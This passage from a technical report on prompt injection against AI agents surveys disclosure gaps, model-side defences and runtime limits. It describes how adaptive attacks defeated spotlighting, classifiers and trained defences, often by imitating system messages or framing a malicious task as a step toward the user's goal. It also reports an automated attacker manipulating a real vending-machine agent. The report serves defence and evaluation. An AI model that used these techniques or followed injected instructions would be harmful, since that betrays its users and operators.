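At least three of Check Point's 11 flaws have CVE numbers, and those three are in LangGraph. LangGrinch is probably a fourth, since Porat describes it as his team's research and LangChain was one of the six frameworks. Tal counts 21 findings and 12 CVEs for the whole project, which also included work on the cloud company Cloudflare. One CVE can cover more than one finding, so these totals do not show exactly how many findings have no CVE.

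Secondhand accounts have added to the confusion. *Black Hat 2026*, a blog post for developers, mentions 11 CVEs in its headline, but states in its text that two flaws received CVEs and lists three in its table. It also says the Agent Framework attack works by writing and importing a Python file, though other accounts describe that as Google's flaw. A public advisory from Microsoft would have given readers a reliable description to check these accounts against.

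Cloudflare's response shows that users may get no notice of a flaw even after the vendor confirms it. Porat and Tal found two critical flaws in Workers, which runs code for many customers on shared machines, that let them read other customers' secrets. Cloudflare confirmed the flaws and paid bounties, but told the researchers that the project's policy was not to issue CVEs or advisories.

Cloudflare publishes the software behind Workers for others to download and run, so it cannot fix every copy itself. This policy might be acceptable if it could. Tal gave the example of someone still running the January 2026 version. The fixes came out in June, but the release notes did not mention them, so that person would have no reason to upgrade. Tal would have accepted an advisory without a CVE, because automated tools could still have used it to warn people.

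*The Runtime Is the Bug* points out that security scanners can still find a flaw that has no CVE, because they also use vendors' advisories, GitHub's database and information about each package. But without a CVE number, someone has to hear about the flaw and then match it by hand across the company's scanner, software inventory and record of repairs.

A team that tracks only CVEs would therefore have learned about LangGrinch and the three LangGraph flaws, but not about the flaws in Microsoft Agent Framework or Cloudflare Workers. It might have seen CVE-2026-4810 without knowing whether that was the ADK flaw from the talk. *The Runtime Is the Bug* cites similar cases from April 2026, when researchers reported that attacks on GitHub-connected agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak secrets. All three companies paid bounties, but none of the findings had a CVE or a public advisory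 at the time.

The shortcut in Strands is harder still to track because no fixed version exists. Wysopal points out in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that the framework's documentation describes the behaviour. AWS tells developers to keep message history where outsiders cannot change it, or to remove tool calls from any history that callers can influence. A software inventory can show that a team uses Strands, but not whether its application follows this advice, so someone has to trace where the application gets its history and who can write to it.

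## Defences in the model and its input filters

The patches for Semantic Kernel, LangChain and LangGraph stop injected text from reaching flawed code, but they don't make the model less likely to follow it. To make the model more resistant, developers train or prompt it to ignore instructions in untrusted content. They also add classifiers, usually smaller models, that flag text likely to be an attack.

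### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's context by authority. The developer's system instructions come first and the user's messages second, while tool results have no authority of their own. Syed and colleagues describe training a model to follow this hierarchy as teaching it to give more weight to text identified as trusted by its position or role markers.

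The training uses conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, a user asks a mail assistant for a summary, and one of the emails asks the assistant to forward a file. The training rewards the model for summarising that email like any other, but not for forwarding the file. Other conversations contain no conflict, such as when a user asks for shorter summaries, and the training rewards the model for complying. Without these conversations, the model could learn to refuse any instruction that the developer had not written.

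OpenAI measures this ability with tests of direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model it released in September, Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts.

The method still relies on the model to infer each passage's rank from tokens, so text that imitates a higher-ranking source can gain some of that source's authority. Ye and colleagues found this when they compared the effects of style and role markers.

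### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting needs no training. The developer's program alters untrusted text before the model reads it, and the developer explains the alteration in the system instructions and tells the model not to obey anything marked that way. For example, the program can put delimiters around a hotel review, replace every space in it with an unusual symbol, or encode it in a different set of characters.

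Delimiters mark only the start and end of the review, while a symbol between all the words marks the whole text as coming from outside. Encoding separates the review even more clearly from the user's request, but the model has to decode it accurately, and weaker models may be unable to. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences.

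A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the prompt does not end with the attacker's words. Neither technique prevents the model from following the attacker's instructions. It can correctly identify an instruction as part of a hotel review and still follow it as a way to help the user.

### Preference training with SecAlign

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a hotel review, and the review ends with an instruction to write a poem instead. The preferred answer is the summary, and the rejected answer is a poem.

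SecAlign's training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a copy of the model from before the training. This comparison discourages changes unrelated to injections. An earlier method, StruQ, trained models only on the correct answer, without showing them which answer to avoid.

Developers can easily produce these training pairs by inserting one ordinary task into the data for another. The preferred answer correctly completes the user's task, and the rejected answer correctly completes the inserted one. However, the model learns only from the injections the developers thought to include, and an attacker can write others.

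### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, a program searches for injections that work on a model, and the developer trains the model on them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to find such injections. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models in simulated scenarios. Each scenario specifies what counts as success and what the attacking model controls, such as part of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool.

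GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing to act. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because of what it can do.

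In one test, GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". The name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which would fit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. These attacks could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

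OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation that let it see the agent's tool calls, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of general ability. This is good performance, but GPT-Red helped train Sol, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model resists different attacks written by other people. On a benchmark of indirect injections from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that an attacker succeeds against Sol within 15 attempts. The two percentages measure different things and cannot be compared directly,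 but the Gray Swan result shows that Sol still had serious weaknesses that the GPT-Red figure did not reveal.

### Prompt Shields and other classifiers

A classifier can inspect the model's input before the model reads it, or inspect its answer or proposed tool call afterwards. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the model.

Prompt Shields is a classifier that Microsoft offers as a cloud service. The developer's program sends it the user's prompt and any documents the model will read. The service reports whether it detected an attack in the prompt and in each document. The program can then stop the request, leave out the suspicious document or ask a person to look at it.

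The service can check only the text it receives. If a developer sends it uploaded files but forgets to send tool results, a malicious hotel review returned by a tool reaches the model unchecked. The prompt and documents also don't show what the agent's tools can do. A request for a copy of an invoice might be harmless if the agent can only read mail, but dangerous if it can also send mail.

A text filter also does not help against attacks that do not depend on what the model reads, such as AutoJack's JavaScript or the forged tool calls in Strands.

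Classifiers also flag some harmless content as attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one in 124,000 public web pages. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, an agent browsing those pages at random would get about 1,240 false alarms for every page with a real injection. An operator tired of these alarms may make the filter less sensitive, which lets more attacks through.

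### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most developers of these defences first tested them on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that such tests reveal little, because a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

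The researchers tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. Their programs generated attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attacks. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to defeat it.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attacks |
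|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep requests and data apart | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Applies SecAlign's preference training | 96% |
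| Protect AI Detector | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

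The results cannot be used to rank the defences because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks, usually those from each defence's original evaluation. However, they show that tests with a fixed set of attacks can be badly misleading. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

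Many of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated system messages, a weakness of any ranking of instructions that a model has to infer from text. Sandwiching failed when the attacker presented the malicious task as a step towards the user's goal, because repeating the goal made the step seem more necessary. Lisichkin used similar framing on Google's sorting agent. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers resembled ordinary office instructions, so a classifier could not have blocked them without also blocking much harmless text.

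Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for catching careless or opportunistic attackers, as long as operators do not rely on them alone. They did not test Prompt Shields, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. Four other classifiers failed, including a commercial one from Google, which is a reason to assume Prompt Shields has the same weakness until someone shows otherwise.

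One objection to the study is that it gave attackers unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and their search program had access to each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not normally get. The researchers did this deliberately to find out whether an attack could break each defence, not how many resources it would take. The vending machine test also weakens the objection, because GPT-Red practised on a copy and then beat the real agent. However, tests on GPT-5 by Hofer and colleagues showed that an attacker without a good copy has a much harder job.

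Another benchmark shows how much a test can miss if it gives the attacker only one try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's replies and changes its approach. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first message, so a test that ended there would have made every defender look almost perfect.

### How developers responded

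Nasr and colleagues did not rule out training in which developers search for new attacks as the model trains. They noted that image classifiers had gained meaningful resistance only through this kind of training, and only to the types of attack included in the search. OpenAI's self-play follows this approach much more closely than StruQ or Meta SecAlign did.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker built to find weaknesses in Atlas's agent before criminals did. Atlas is a web browser whose agent can view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI built the attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The same month, the company acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

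Anthropic tested its browser agents with and without safeguards around the model, using an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without the safeguards, 13.8% of all attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's earlier safeguards barely changed these rates, but improved ones reduced them to 1.9% and 1.4%, a larger reduction than came from switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

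These figures suggest that outer defences can work better than Nasr's classifiers did. However, Anthropic designed both the safeguards and the attacker, and an attacker built to defeat the new safeguards might have succeeded more often. PYMNTS reports that an adaptive attacker's success rate of about 1% against Anthropic's defences still represents meaningful risk.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

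Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. The cards now contain more evidence on prompt injection than they did in 2025, but the tests vary in who wrote the attacks, whether the attacks adapted to the model, and whether safeguards outside the model were on.

In July 2026, Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5 with results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces these figures:

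| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not quoted | 20.8% |

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also includes Gray Swan's results on 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. Attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts against Astra, and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card, probably because the attacks were different, so Astra's 8.5% cannot be ranked against the 2.0% for Opus 5. Comparisons within a single card are fairer, and in OpenAI's results Astra was clearly more resistant than Sol.

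The attacks in OpenAI's test came from Gray Swan's competitions in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release. They were probably not adapted to Astra, so the test has some of the limits that Nasr and colleagues criticised in fixed collections. OpenAI's internal tests used GPT-Red, which can revise its attacks. Resistance to its indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But OpenAI continued to train its models with the GPT-Red approach, so Astra had been prepared for attacks of this kind.

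OpenAI also ran a test less similar to Astra's training. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Astra. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. The product announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it more resistant. The card also reports that, in coding and computer-use settings, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. Those requests come from the user, so a model can get better at resisting injected instructions while becoming more willing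 to help a user who means harm.

Cheaper models may be less resistant to prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October for quick, repetitive work. The model largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces. This matters for orchestrators because a developer may have a budget model read web pages and emails to save money.

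The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting and had no outer safeguards. With safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%, and with reasoning also turned off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. A team that calls the same model from its own orchestrator may not have those safeguards, so it cannot assume the same result.

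### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low attack success rate can still leave an agent exposed, because an attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63.4%, and 500 give 99.3%. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the figure for 100 attempts to 9.5%, but 1,000 attempts still give 63.2%. An attacker can make 1,000 attempts by sending one malicious email to each of a company's 1,000 employees.

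Comparing the formula's predictions with published results shows that real attempts are not independent. Each prediction below applies the formula to that test's single-attempt success rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
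| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and cover attacks that Gray Swan rated as very strong. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover the model with extended reasoning and no external safeguards. With safeguards, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

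The formula overestimates the risk in every row. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from about 5 percentage points at ten attempts to about 36 at 100, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard scenarios. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate would be 1%, and the formula would predict success in 63 scenarios after 100 attempts at each, but the attacker would succeed in only one. An operator whose agent was in that scenario would face a 100% risk from the first attempt.

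Other kinds of dependence can raise the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure improves the next attempt, so *p* rises over time. An email that works on one employee's assistant will probably also work on the assistants of colleagues who use the same model and tools. But an operator who notices the first failed attempts can block the sender before the attacker finds a version that works.

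Readers can also use the formula to spot figures that are not comparable. Hofer and colleagues reported a success rate of 4.7% against GPT-5 and at least one success in four attempts on 30% of their task combinations. If each attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, the chance of at least one success in four is at most 18.8%, even if the attempts are not independent. An "attempt" must therefore mean something different in each figure, perhaps because the researchers tested each injection several times.

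Operators comparing models should look for attack success rates at a realistic number of attempts and for the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Fifteen attempts may be far too few for an agent that reads a public mailbox, because anyone can write to that mailbox as often as they like.

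## Limiting what a redirected agent can do

Even a model that resists most injections will follow some of them, so developers also limit what an agent can do after an attacker redirects it. They build these limits into the runtime layer, meaning the orchestrator and the machine it runs on. Most of these limits work even if the model doesn't detect the attack, and the earliest take effect before the model writes a tool call.

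### Encoding inserted text

Semantic Kernel lets developers write a whole conversation as one template, with tags that mark the system and user messages. The program inserts values such as an email, and Semantic Kernel then splits the text at the tags to build the chat history. In the original design, Semantic Kernel treated any tags in the email like the developer's own, so a stranger's email could add a system message or attach an image.

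Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes the fix. Semantic Kernel now encodes every inserted value by default, replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes, so it finds no tags in the email when it splits the template. It then decodes the email and passes it to the model as ordinary text from the user.

This encoding stops the email from being treated as a system message, but the model still reads any instructions in it. The email also arrives under the user role, which has more authority than a tool result. Results returned during the normal tool loop don't pass through a template, so the encoding doesn't apply to them.

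*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* measured the effect of encoding in programs that send the whole template to the model as a single message. In one set of tests, the inserted text contained an instruction to abandon the task and print a marker.

| Model | Attack success rate, raw text | Attack success rate, encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
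| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Encoding helped only against fake role markers that contain angle brackets. Some prompt formats mark roles with headings or colons, which encoding doesn't change. GPT-3.5 Turbo also followed plain instructions without a fake role almost every time, so an attacker had little need to fake one. Semantic Kernel may benefit even less than the table suggests, because it decodes the text before the model reads it, and any fake markers reappear as part of the user's message.

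Developers can turn the encoding off for one variable, for function results in one template, or for all templates. Doing so is reasonable for text the developer wrote, but dangerous if someone later puts outside text in the same variable. The encoding also skipped collections and custom data types until a change that Microsoft (2025) announced that August. Semantic Kernel now raises an error when a template receives one of these. To clear the error, the developer has to encode the data by hand and turn off automatic encoding for that variable, but a developer in a hurry might turn off the automatic encoding without encoding the data.

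Microsoft Agent Framework has a similar weakness in its context providers, components that add memories or retrieved documents to a conversation. They can insert messages under any role, including system, so Microsoft advises developers to attach only providers they trust.

### Offering fewer tools

By default, Semantic Kernel describes every function in every registered plugin to the model. According to Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors*, a developer can instead pass a list of functions with each request. When a user asks the mail assistant for a summary, the program can offer the mail tool and leave out the file search and messaging tools. Then, even if an injected email redirects the model, the model can't use those tools to search files or send messages.

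The attacker can still misuse the tools on the list. The assistant could open emails the user didn't ask about or write a false summary. If the user asks for replies, the messaging tool has to go back on the list, and the attacker can try to change the recipient.

The program can safely base the list of tools on a button the user pressed or on text the user wrote. If a model chooses the tools after reading the mail, an injection can influence that choice too.

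An empty list of functions turns function calling off in .NET, but in Python an empty list of included functions has no effect, so the model is offered every function. If a Python program finds that a user may use no tools and passes on the empty list, that user's agent gets all of them. Python developers who want no tools have to choose a separate setting, NoneInvoke.

### Running code before the function

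In Semantic Kernel's manual mode, the developer's code can refuse a tool call, but the developer also has to write the rest of the loop, including the steps that return results and errors to the model.

Filters let a developer keep the automatic loop and still inspect each call. Microsoft's *What are Filters?* explains that a function invocation filter receives the function and its arguments, and the function runs only if the filter calls a step named "next". A sample filter in Microsoft's training material checks whether the user has given permission. If not, it skips "next" and returns a message saying that the user did not approve the operation. Requiring the call to "next" is a good default because a developer who forgets it gets a tool that doesn't work instead of one that runs unchecked.

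The checks protect only the calls that go through them, and developers can easily leave some out. Semantic Kernel has another filter type, the auto function invocation filter, which can also access the chat history and end the loop. It runs only in automatic mode, so a team that puts its checks there and later switches to manual mode loses them. A program that uses the chat service directly, without passing it the kernel, runs no filters.

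The order of filters can matter too. If one filter approves a file path and a later one rewrites it, the function uses a path that nobody checked. Microsoft warns that the order is not guaranteed when developers register filters through dependency injection, a common way of assembling .NET programs. It recommends adding filters directly to the kernel when their order matters.

Ending the loop may also come too late. When a model returns several calls at once, the Python version runs them concurrently, according to Microsoft, while the .NET version runs them one after another unless the developer changes the setting. By the time a Python filter detects a suspicious result and stops the loop, the other functions may have already started. Checks on dangerous functions should therefore happen before those functions run.

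### Checking the arguments

A filter that checks only the tool's name would have allowed the call that saved a file in the Windows Startup folder, because the function was meant to save files. Microsoft advises Agent Framework developers to check the type, range and length of each argument and compare it with known good values.

The pseudocode below does this for an agent that makes charts and saves them in one folder:

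```
function before_each_call(call, next):
    if call.tool not in tools_for_this_request:
        return refuse("tool not available")

    if call.tool == "save_chart":
        path = call.arguments["path"]

        if path is not text:
            return refuse("path must be text")

        full_path = resolve(CHARTS_FOLDER, path)
        if full_path is not inside CHARTS_FOLDER:
            return refuse("folder not permitted")

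        call.arguments["path"] = full_path

    return next(call)
```

Like Microsoft's patched download function, the filter converts the path to its full form before checking it. It then replaces the model's argument with the full path, so the function uses the same path the filter checked. The refusal messages are fixed text because repeating the rejected path would put more of the attacker's words into the context.

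An injection can still overwrite last month's chart or save a false one, since both actions stay inside the folder. Similarly, a filter can restrict the messaging tool to addresses in the company directory, which prevents the model from sending the salary spreadsheet to outsiders but not to the wrong colleague. Ordinary code can check whether a value is permitted much more easily than whether it is the one the user wanted.

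### Asking a person

A person may be able to judge whether a tool call is what the user wanted. Agent Framework runs tools without approval by default, but a developer can mark individual tools as requiring it. According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, when the model calls a marked tool, the run ends with a request that contains the function's name and arguments. The developer's program shows the request to the user and passes the user's answer back in a new run.

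Approval can stop calls that pass every automatic check but look wrong to the user, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account, if the program displays enough detail. In the same tutorial, the .NET example prints only the function's name, while the Python example also prints the arguments. A user who has asked for a reply and sees only the messaging function's name will approve the call without knowing that the recipient has changed.

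Even when the arguments are on screen, users can see what the agent is about to do but not whose text led to it. A message to "the meeting organiser" looks fine if the user doesn't know that the address came from a stranger's email. Agent Framework has an experimental feature that labels data by source. When it stops a call, it can show the label that made it do so, which would help here.

The other weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, or 8,800 times in a year of 220 working days, and an attacker causes one of those requests. The user has to notice that one among thousands of others, nearly all of which should be approved.

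Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, lists fatigue and delay among the drawbacks of approval, but still rates approval and sandboxing as the most secure of six strategies. The ratings are his own judgement and his experiment did not test approval, so neither shows how quickly users stop paying attention.

Microsoft recommends requiring user approval mainly for tools that change data, reveal sensitive information, affect many records or do something irreversible, which would limit the number of requests. But in a comment in its sample code for a tool that looks up the weather, Microsoft tells developers to require approval every time in production. Developers who follow that instruction will train users to approve requests out of habit.

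### Permissions and identity

A call that gets past all these checks runs with whatever permissions the agent has. Under the principle of least privilege, a developer grants only the permissions the agent's work requires. Many agents have far more because they inherit credentials from the environment they run in. For example, a script started by a coding agent can often read every API key the developer stored in environment variables.

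This limits the damage from software flaws as well as from injections. If the hotel agent's process could only read the hotel records, an attacker who ran code in it would have needed another flaw to get much further.

Agents can also have more access than the people who use them. Goel gives the example of a company assistant with credentials for all of the company's source code. An employee who can't open a repository can ask the assistant for its contents. On-behalf-of tokens fix this by limiting the agent to the current user's access.

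Restricting an agent to the user's permissions does not help when an attacker wants something the user is allowed to see. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, the database agent had exactly the same access as the person asking the question, and the thefts still worked. An access token limited to the data needed for each question would have stopped them. If the user asks which department someone works in, the agent needs only the public table, even when the user has access to more.

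Microsoft also recommends giving agents their own identities rather than a developer's. An administrator can then restrict or disable an agent without locking out a person. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service provides these identities for cloud systems. On a single computer, the simplest option is to run the agent under a separate user account.

A separate account alone would probably not have stopped AutoJack, though. Accounts on the same computer usually share its local network connections, so the browsing agent could still have reached AutoGen Studio, which would then have started the attacker's program under the developer's account. A virtual machine, or a container with its own network, blocks that route because "localhost" inside it means the virtual machine or container itself.

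### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

The main protection for agents that need a general shell or write their own scripts is a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks their code can reach. Windows Sandbox, which Microsoft suggests for short experiments, also deletes its contents when the user closes it, including anything an attacker installed.

A sandbox restricts only the code that runs inside it. SessionsPythonPlugin failed because a function on the host copied the attacker's file out of the sandbox. Goel describes a similar weakness in agents that can start a company's build and deployment pipeline. The agent may run in a tightly restricted container, but the pipeline runs elsewhere, often with production credentials. An injected change to a build script can therefore do things that the agent could not. A developer has to treat everything the agent can start as part of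 what it can reach.

A sandbox does not protect the data inside it. If the agent needs customer records to do its job, an injection can make it read them and, if it has a way to, send them out. An allowlist of destinations blocks connections to a server that the attacker runs, so it would have blocked the final step of many attacks that Willison lists.

The attacker can still use a permitted destination. In the GitHub attack, the agent published private information in a pull request on GitHub, which a coding agent must be able to reach. Filtering by domain name is therefore often too coarse, and some companies also check individual tool calls at a gateway.

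Blocklists of malicious sites are weaker, because an attacker can register a new address. Microsoft offers one in its endpoint security products, but says it covers an agent's browser only if the browser's traffic goes through the part of the operating system that the product inspects. Microsoft also recommends a firewall rule that keeps other computers from connecting to AutoGen Studio. The rule is sensible, but it would not have blocked AutoJack, because that connection came from the same computer.

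### The Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two as a simple way to decide when an agent needs a person to supervise it. Within one session, an agent working on its own should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent has to work under supervision, such as human approval, or start a new session with a fresh context. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property is broader. It includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, so the rule also covers damage other than data theft.

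The mail assistant has all three properties. A developer could remove the messaging tool and let the assistant read and summarise everything, or keep the tool and limit the assistant to mail from inside the company. The second option assumes that no colleague forwards a stranger's email.

Willison objected that two properties can be enough for an attack. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, Google's sorting agent needed no secrets to do its job, but Lisichkin used one of its comments to start a more powerful agent. One could count the sorting agent's trusted account as access to a sensitive system, but the rule would then depend on someone recognizing that access in an agent whose only job was to sort and comment.

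The other pairs have problems too. An agent with untrusted inputs and private data but no power to act can mislead its user into making a payment or deleting a file. The rule also counts only the abilities that developers meant to provide. A hotel agent with one search function was not designed to change anything, but a flaw in the search let an attacker run code.

Starting a new session may not remove untrusted input either. If the agent saves memories and loads them the next day, an injection can return with them, even though the new session appears free of untrusted input. Injections can also spread between agents, because a specialist agent's summary may pass an attacker's instructions to the coordinating agent.

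The Rule of Two is therefore better at identifying dangerous designs than at certifying safe ones. An agent with all three properties and no supervision almost certainly needs changes. An agent with two still needs the other controls, and if an agent relies on human approval for its third property, its safety depends on how carefully the person reviews what they approve.

### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

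Developers often give agents broad access because they fear that a restricted agent will fail at its work. Goel, who works at Microsoft, gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell, and ran each of four scenarios ten times without a restriction and ten times with a simple one.

| Scenario | Restriction | Unsafe runs, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
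| Agent uses the shell where file tools would do | Shorter list of tools | 4 and 0 | 7 and 6 |
| Agent follows instructions in a repository file | Filter on the content it reads | 9 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Agent reads secrets from its environment | Secrets removed from the environment | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Pipeline script leaks secrets | Policy check on the script | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

The content filter, which looks for malicious text, performed worst. It also added the most time, about 54 minutes, because the agent kept retrying to get around the missing content. The three restrictions on tools, secrets and scripts left no unsafe runs. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory calls.

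These are small numbers. A restriction that fails in 26% of runs would still show no failures in about one of every 20 sets of ten runs. The drop in completed tasks is just as uncertain, because the difference between seven and six is a single run. All four scenarios were also artificial, and real work more often needs the access that a restriction removes. The difference between the content filter and the others is large enough to take seriously, but a company can't use these results to estimate how many tasks it would lose.

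A fixed list of tools also has to include every tool the agent might need during a task. Two research systems restrict calls more finely. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and the rules can change as the task proceeds. According to Goel, AgenTRIM gives the agent only the tools it needs at each step, and is meant to avoid both granting unnecessary tools and withholding necessary ones.

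Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to find a report in the private files and then check the mail for comments on it. A fixed tool list has to include both file search and mail access for the whole task. A system that chooses tools at each step can remove file search before the assistant opens the first email, so an injection in the mail can't use it. But the report is still in the context, and if the next step is to send a reply, the attacker can try to get the report's contents into the message.

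Restricting tools at each step also shifts some of the risk to whatever chooses the tools. An attacker can't change rules that a developer writes in advance, but these rules take work to write and will sometimes block an unexpected but legitimate step. A model can adapt the rules to each task with less effort. However, if it reads the same emails as the agent, an attacker can use them to try to make it allow the file search at the next step.

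### Looking for an attack that has already happened

When all these controls fail, the host may still show signs of the attack. A program that answers questions about hotels rarely needs to open a command shell, connect to an unknown server or put a file in a Startup folder. Security software on the host can record such events without analyzing prompts, and Microsoft recommends examining them together with warnings from the filters around the model.

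Upgrading Semantic Kernel prevents new attacks through the two patched flaws, but it doesn't reveal or undo earlier ones. A file that an attacker put in the Startup folder will still run at the next sign-in, and a stolen password works until somebody changes it. Microsoft therefore advises operators to search for signs of attack across the whole period in which a vulnerable version ran. For the file-writing flaw in .NET, that includes any time on version 1.70.0, which the first notice wrongly listed as fixed.

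Microsoft supplies sample searches for this purpose, but they look back only 30 days. A team that installed the fix on 10 February and ran the searches on 7 May, when Microsoft published them, would have seen events only from 7 April onwards, and none from the time when it was vulnerable. To search further back, a team has to change the period by hand, which works only if the company still has the logs.

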